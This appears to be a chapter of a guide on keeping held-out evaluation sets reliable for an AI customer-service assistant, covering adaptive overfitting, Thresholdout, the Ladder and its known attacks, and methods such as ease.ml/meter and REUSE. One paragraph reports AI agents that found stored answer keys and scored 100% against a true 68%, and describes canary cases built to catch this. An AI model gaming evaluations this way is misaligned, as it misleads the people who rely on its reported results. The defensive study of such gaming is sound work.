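The clinical study also shows why a team should wait for the held-out result before it releases anything. An automated search for better grading prompts found improvements of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but these did not appear on 47 held-out ones. In one search, the new prompt did better on eight items and worse on three, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.23). In an earlier search, the researchers saved the winning prompt for use before checking it on held-out data, where its false-alarm rate was 21.9%. They later measured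 the starting prompt on the held-out set before each search began, so the final check needed only one run of the winning prompt.

A held-out set stops protecting against overfitting if developers consult it often. Suppose the shop has 200 held-out cases and the developers learn only whether each version they submit is acceptable. By the counting argument for adaptive choice, the shop can be 95% sure that every score is within 10 points of the true pass rate after one check, 13 points after four and 28 points after 40. If the developers see the exact pass rate at each of four checks, the margin is 22 points instead of 13. These are worst-case figures, but they support consulting the held-out set only a few times per development cycle and reporting only as much as the decision requires.

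Reading the held-out failures uses up the set much faster. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* cites a project, Trace2Policy, that used errors on held-out cases to guide a round of refinement. After such a round, the cases are development cases, even if the team still calls them held-out.

If AI agents do the development, telling them not to look at the evaluation data may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found stored answer keys in their working environment and scored 100% when their true pass rate was 68%. In Wahi's later system, the optimiser has no access to files or tools and receives only the training cases. The system also includes "canary" cases that no agent could pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

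Wahi's system gives a warning when the training pass rate rises and the held-out pass rate does not. This warning is sensible with a large held-out set, but Wahi's evaluation sets had between 9 and 100 cases in total. If a revision fixes a problem that occurs in 2% of conversations, a held-out set of 20 cases has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, the warning would appear even though the improvement was real.

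### Thresholdout

Some methods let developers consult held-out cases many times by controlling what each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues proposed one called Thresholdout. The team sets a threshold $T$ for how far the development and held-out scores may differ, an amount of random noise, and a budget $B$. For each version that the developers submit, a program does the following:

1. It calculates the version's scores on the development set and the held-out set.
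2. It adds noise to $T$ and compares the result with the difference between the two scores.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the development score, which the developers already know.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

At step 3, the developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree. At step 4 they learn more, but the noise hides the effect of any single case. This protection comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. The number of versions the program can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided few of those versions overfit.

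Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on their random data, where a classifier that was right half the time had scored 63% on an ordinary held-out set. With $T$ set to 4 points, the classifier hardly overfitted the held-out records, so its reported accuracy was close to its true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

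Those experiments used 10,000 held-out records and less noise than the proof requires. For 40 versions, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem would require about 5 million cases even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, but the threshold in their experiments, $4/\sqrt{n}$, doesn't suit the shop either. It is 4 points for 10,000 records and 40 points for 100 cases, so the program would almost always treat the shop's 14-point adaptivity gap as agreement.

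### The Ladder and the attacks on it

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where contestants mainly need to know their best score so far. It works in steps of a fixed size $\eta$:

1. The organiser scores the new submission on the hidden cases.
2. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than $\eta$, the organiser reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
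3. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best score.

With steps of 5 points, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A contestant's whole history of feedback is therefore a short list of when those rises happened and how large they were. With a suitable step size, the error in the best score after $k$ submissions is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

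so even a huge number of submissions adds little to it.

Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that needs no chosen step size. It reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. This version withstood the boosting attack, in which a contestant combines the better of many random answer lists. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows only that the Ladder did little harm to a leaderboard that was already accurate.

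Other researchers soon found ways around it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) attacked the version with no fixed step. The contestant submits a list that is half "yes" and half "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each new submission. A lucky swap corrects two answers and raises the accuracy by $2/n$. This is more than the standard error of the difference, about $\sqrt{2}/n$, so the improvement always counts. The contestant keeps the lucky swaps, undoes the others and climbs the leaderboard without learning anything about the subject. If the shop used this rule, a developer could exceed the margin by patching any two failing cases without breaking another.

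A fixed step prevents this but needs far more data. By Zheng's rule of thumb, the number of cases must grow with the inverse cube of the step size, or about 1,000 cases for steps of 0.1 and a million for steps of 0.01. The rule omits a logarithmic factor, and Zheng's full bound requires about 13 million cases for an error of 0.01 with 40 submissions and 95% confidence. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls, because each account receives its own feedback. Five developers who each had a separate Ladder and shared their results would need about five times as many cases.

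Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found another attack that works well on small datasets. The contestant submits one simple model for each available variable and keeps the variable from the last submission that raised the reported score. That variable must match the hidden answers fairly well, if only by chance. The contestant then tries adding each of the remaining variables and repeats the process.

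They tested this on 120 simulated records with 1,000 variables, none of which was related to the outcome. They divided the records about equally among training, the public leaderboard and the final test. After ten rounds, the reported error had fallen to about 0.4, although the true error was still close to 1, the error of a model that always predicts the average. The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed reporting an average over random redraws of the hidden cases, which makes it harder to tell which submission really helped. In their experiments, this method resisted overfitting better than the original Ladder.

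Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder also explains why overfitting is sometimes mild in practice. A team that uses its test set only to ask whether a new version is well above the previous best is informally following the Ladder's rule. The shop's developers don't do this, because they keep any revision that raises the score and read every failure.

### Reporting the gap or only the decision

A team may care more about how badly it is overfitting than about its exact score. Hubis and colleagues built ease.ml/meter to measure the degree of overfitting. Developers can read everything in the development set, but only the people who label the data can see the hidden test set. When the developers submit a version, the system reports the difference between that version's scores on the two sets as one of several bands, such as 0 to 5 points. It also guarantees that the test score is within a stated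 distance of the true score.

Hubis and colleagues calculated how many hidden cases the system would need to check ten versions with an error of at most 1 point and 99% confidence:

| Method | Hidden cases needed |
|---|---|
| A new test set for every version | 380,000 |
| One test set, with a band reported for each version | 108,000 |
| One test set, with only the worst band so far reported | 66,000 |
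| The same, with looser guarantees when the difference is large | 38,000 |

The last figure is the same as it would be for ten versions written before anybody saw a result. Reporting only the worst band so far requires fewer cases because that report can change only a few times, which limits what developers can learn. But after one bad version, the developers can't tell whether a later version has reduced the difference. When the developers have used up the agreed number of checks, the labellers supply a new test set and the developers receive the old one to read. The developers decide what to do about a large difference.

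*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, a method that reveals even less. It is designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves or other software. The program proposing changes receives only the evaluator's decision to accept or reject each one. The evaluator counts recoveries $R$ and regressions $G$, then calculates the chance of getting at least $R$ heads in $R+G$ tosses of a fair coin. It accepts the change only if this chance is small enough.

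The evaluator becomes stricter as the search continues. With one proposed change per round, the chance of error it allows in round $t$, after $m$ accepted changes, is

$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(m+1)(m+2)\binom{t-1}{m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't a real improvement. The binomial coefficient counts the different orders in which the earlier decisions could have happened, which is how the method accounts for adaptive reuse.

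Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that tuned a classifier of forest land for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. Every change accepted with REUSE was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted with other methods were not. The final classifier produced with REUSE scored within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The experiments used evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples.

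### Why 100 cases are too few for these methods

All of these methods need fewer cases than drawing a new set every time, but they still need thousands. To be 95% sure that the hidden score was within 5 points of the truth for 40 versions, the shop would need about 3,500 hidden cases using ease.ml/meter and reporting only the worst band. Writing them at 15 minutes each would take about 880 hours. With 100 cases, the margin would be 30 points.

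By Zheng's rule of thumb, a Ladder with 100 cases would need steps of about 22 points, so the shop's entire rise from 70% to 92% would be about one step. REUSE would soon become impossible to satisfy. If $\alpha$ is 5% and half of each round's allowance goes to estimating the size of the gain, the first revision would have to fix eight cases and break none. By round 40, after five accepted revisions, the next revision would have to fix 41 cases and break none, but the first version failed only 30.

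Limiting feedback still reduces overfitting for a small team, but these calculations show that the shop can't rely on a mathematical guarantee. It should check its held-out set rarely instead of looking for a way to check it 40 times.

### Reading failures on one set and claiming gains on another

Hiding cases also has a practical drawback, because developers learn how to improve an assistant by reading its failures. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call error analysis "the most important activity in evals" and report spending 60% to 80% of development time in their projects on error analysis and evaluation. Their procedure starts with an expert who reads at least 30 conversations and writes down what went wrong in each, before a language model suggests anything. The expert then groups the notes into kinds of failure and keeps reading until nothing new turns up, usually after about 100 conversations.

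None of this is possible if developers see only "accepted" or "rejected". Lumer and colleagues found that even an automated optimiser needed detailed comments to improve on held-out tasks.

A team can mostly avoid the conflict by using different cases for the two purposes. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, advises splitting a large development set into an "Eyeball" set, whose examples the team looks at, and a "Blackbox" set, whose examples it doesn't. As 1cademy's *Detecting Eyeball Dev Set Overfitting* explains, developers overfit the Eyeball set faster because they get to know its examples. If the Eyeball score rises much faster than the Blackbox score, they have overfitted the Eyeball set.

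The shop's developers can therefore read the development cases as often as they like, write rules in response and use the score to spot mistakes, but they shouldn't report that score as the assistant's quality. Any claim of improvement must be based on held-out cases whose conversations they haven't read. Overfitting the development set then wastes some effort but doesn't mislead anyone about the result.

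This arrangement will sometimes frustrate the developers, who will want to know which cases failed when the held-out score is disappointing. If the shop lets them look, it should move those cases to the development set and write replacements. Otherwise the developers can read new conversations from the same period, which will contain many of the same kinds of failure.

A team that runs only part of its evaluation set to save money may be able to use the rest as a cheap held-out set. She and Lin found that 200 questions, 38.5% of a full benchmark run, could estimate the full score to within about one point on average if a program chose each question based on earlier results. They deployed fixed subsets instead because these were simpler to operate. Always running the same subset concentrates reuse on fewer questions, but the remaining questions can be held out if the developers have never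 read them or used their results.

### Replacing old cases

A held-out set from last year can be free of overfitting and still be out of date. *AI Evals* recommends reviewing at least 100 new conversations in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and always including some chosen at random. A team that reads only complaints will miss problems that users don't report.

How a team chooses cases to replace affects what the score means. Husain and Shankar suggest retiring tests that always pass, which makes sense for a regression suite because those tests cost money and reveal little. But if the shop did this with a random sample of conversations, the pass rate would fall even if the assistant stayed the same. To keep estimating how often customers get good answers, the shop should both remove and add cases at random.

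Husain and Shankar accept that scores from different editions of an evaluation set may not be comparable, and recommend tracking long-term progress with measures such as how many customers leave. But a team can link the scores from two editions by running both on the same version of the assistant. In the worked example, the shop's latest version passed 92% of the old cases and 75% of cases from current traffic. The developers should run the next version on the new cases and compare its score with 75%. They should not add 17 points to every new score to keep the graph continuous, because that would build the old overfitting into the new scores.

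Running the first version on both sets helps explain the drop. The developers wrote it before they had seen results on either set, and it passed 70% of each, so there is no sign that the new cases are harder. If it had passed only 60% of the new ones, about 10 points of the drop would probably have come from harder cases. With 100 cases in each set, this comparison has a margin of error of about 13 points. Replacing only 25 cases at a time would halve the margin, but the developers would keep using overfitted cases for longer. The comparison also requires the shop to keep the first version's prompt and tools, and its supplier to keep the same model available.

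Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, builds its evaluation set from its engineers' real sessions, according to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, which the company published in March 2026. It traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives both a task and a known solution. It replaces the set every few months as people's use of the assistant changes. From the first edition to the third, the average task roughly doubled in lines of code and number of files.

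Cursor also runs controlled experiments with real users, because code that passes a grader can still be worse to work with. In one experiment, it removed the assistant's semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact words, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large collections of code. The company looks for several measures that move together instead of optimising any single one. Jain reports that the internal rankings match users' experience better than public benchmarks do. But Cursor is describing its own product, and Jain gives no estimate of the adaptivity gap. The tasks also come from Cursor's own engineers, who may use the assistant differently from its customers.

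### A schedule for the shop

Suppose the shop's developers plan another 40 revisions over the next four months, about ten a month. They could organise the work like this:

| When | What the shop does | Main staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first new revision | Writes 300 cases from random recent conversations, with 100 for development and 200 held out, and keeps each customer's cases together. Runs the current version on both sets and files the held-out result unread. | 75 hours |
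| After every revision | Runs the 100 development cases and reads the failures. Runs the old 100 cases as a regression suite. | As now |
| After every 10 revisions | Asks somebody outside the team to run the held-out set and report only whether its pass rate is more than 10 points below the development one. | Very little |
| Every month | Reads 100 new conversations and adds any important failures to the regression suite. | 8 hours |
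| After 40 revisions | Compares the starting and final versions on the held-out set, then gives that set to the developers and writes 200 new held-out cases. | 50 hours |

The developers add new failures to the regression suite so that the development set remains a random sample. Adding only difficult cases to the development set would lower its score, which could hide overfitting.

The monthly check is good at detecting a large gap. It would give a warning about nine times in ten if the true gap were 14 points, as it was after the first 40 revisions, but only about one time in 25 if the gap were 5 points. After a warning, the developers should find rules in the prompt that apply to very few customers and make them more general or delete them. They should also write new development cases and leave the held-out failures unread.

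Two hundred cases are too few to measure one month's improvement, so the shop should wait until the end to claim a gain. If the 40 revisions again fix 16% of cases and break 8%, the net gain will be 8 points with a margin of about 7, just enough to show that the assistant has improved. With 100 held-out cases, the margin would be nearly 10 points and the result would be inconclusive.

The held-out set uses the same grader as the development set, so the shop also needs to check the grader. After the 40 revisions, experts could regrade both versions' replies to the 200 cases in about 33 hours, though this would detect only a large fault. An A/B test could then show whether customers notice the difference. Under the earlier assumptions, an 8-point gain would raise satisfaction by 2.8 points, and the test would need about 3,100 ratings per version to detect this.

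If 75 hours is too much to spend at the start, the shop could keep its old cases for development and write only 100 held-out cases, which would take 25 hours. It should then run them once, on the final version. The score would have a margin of error of about 8 points, but it would still be a better estimate of the assistant's quality than a score from cases the developers had used for 80 revisions.
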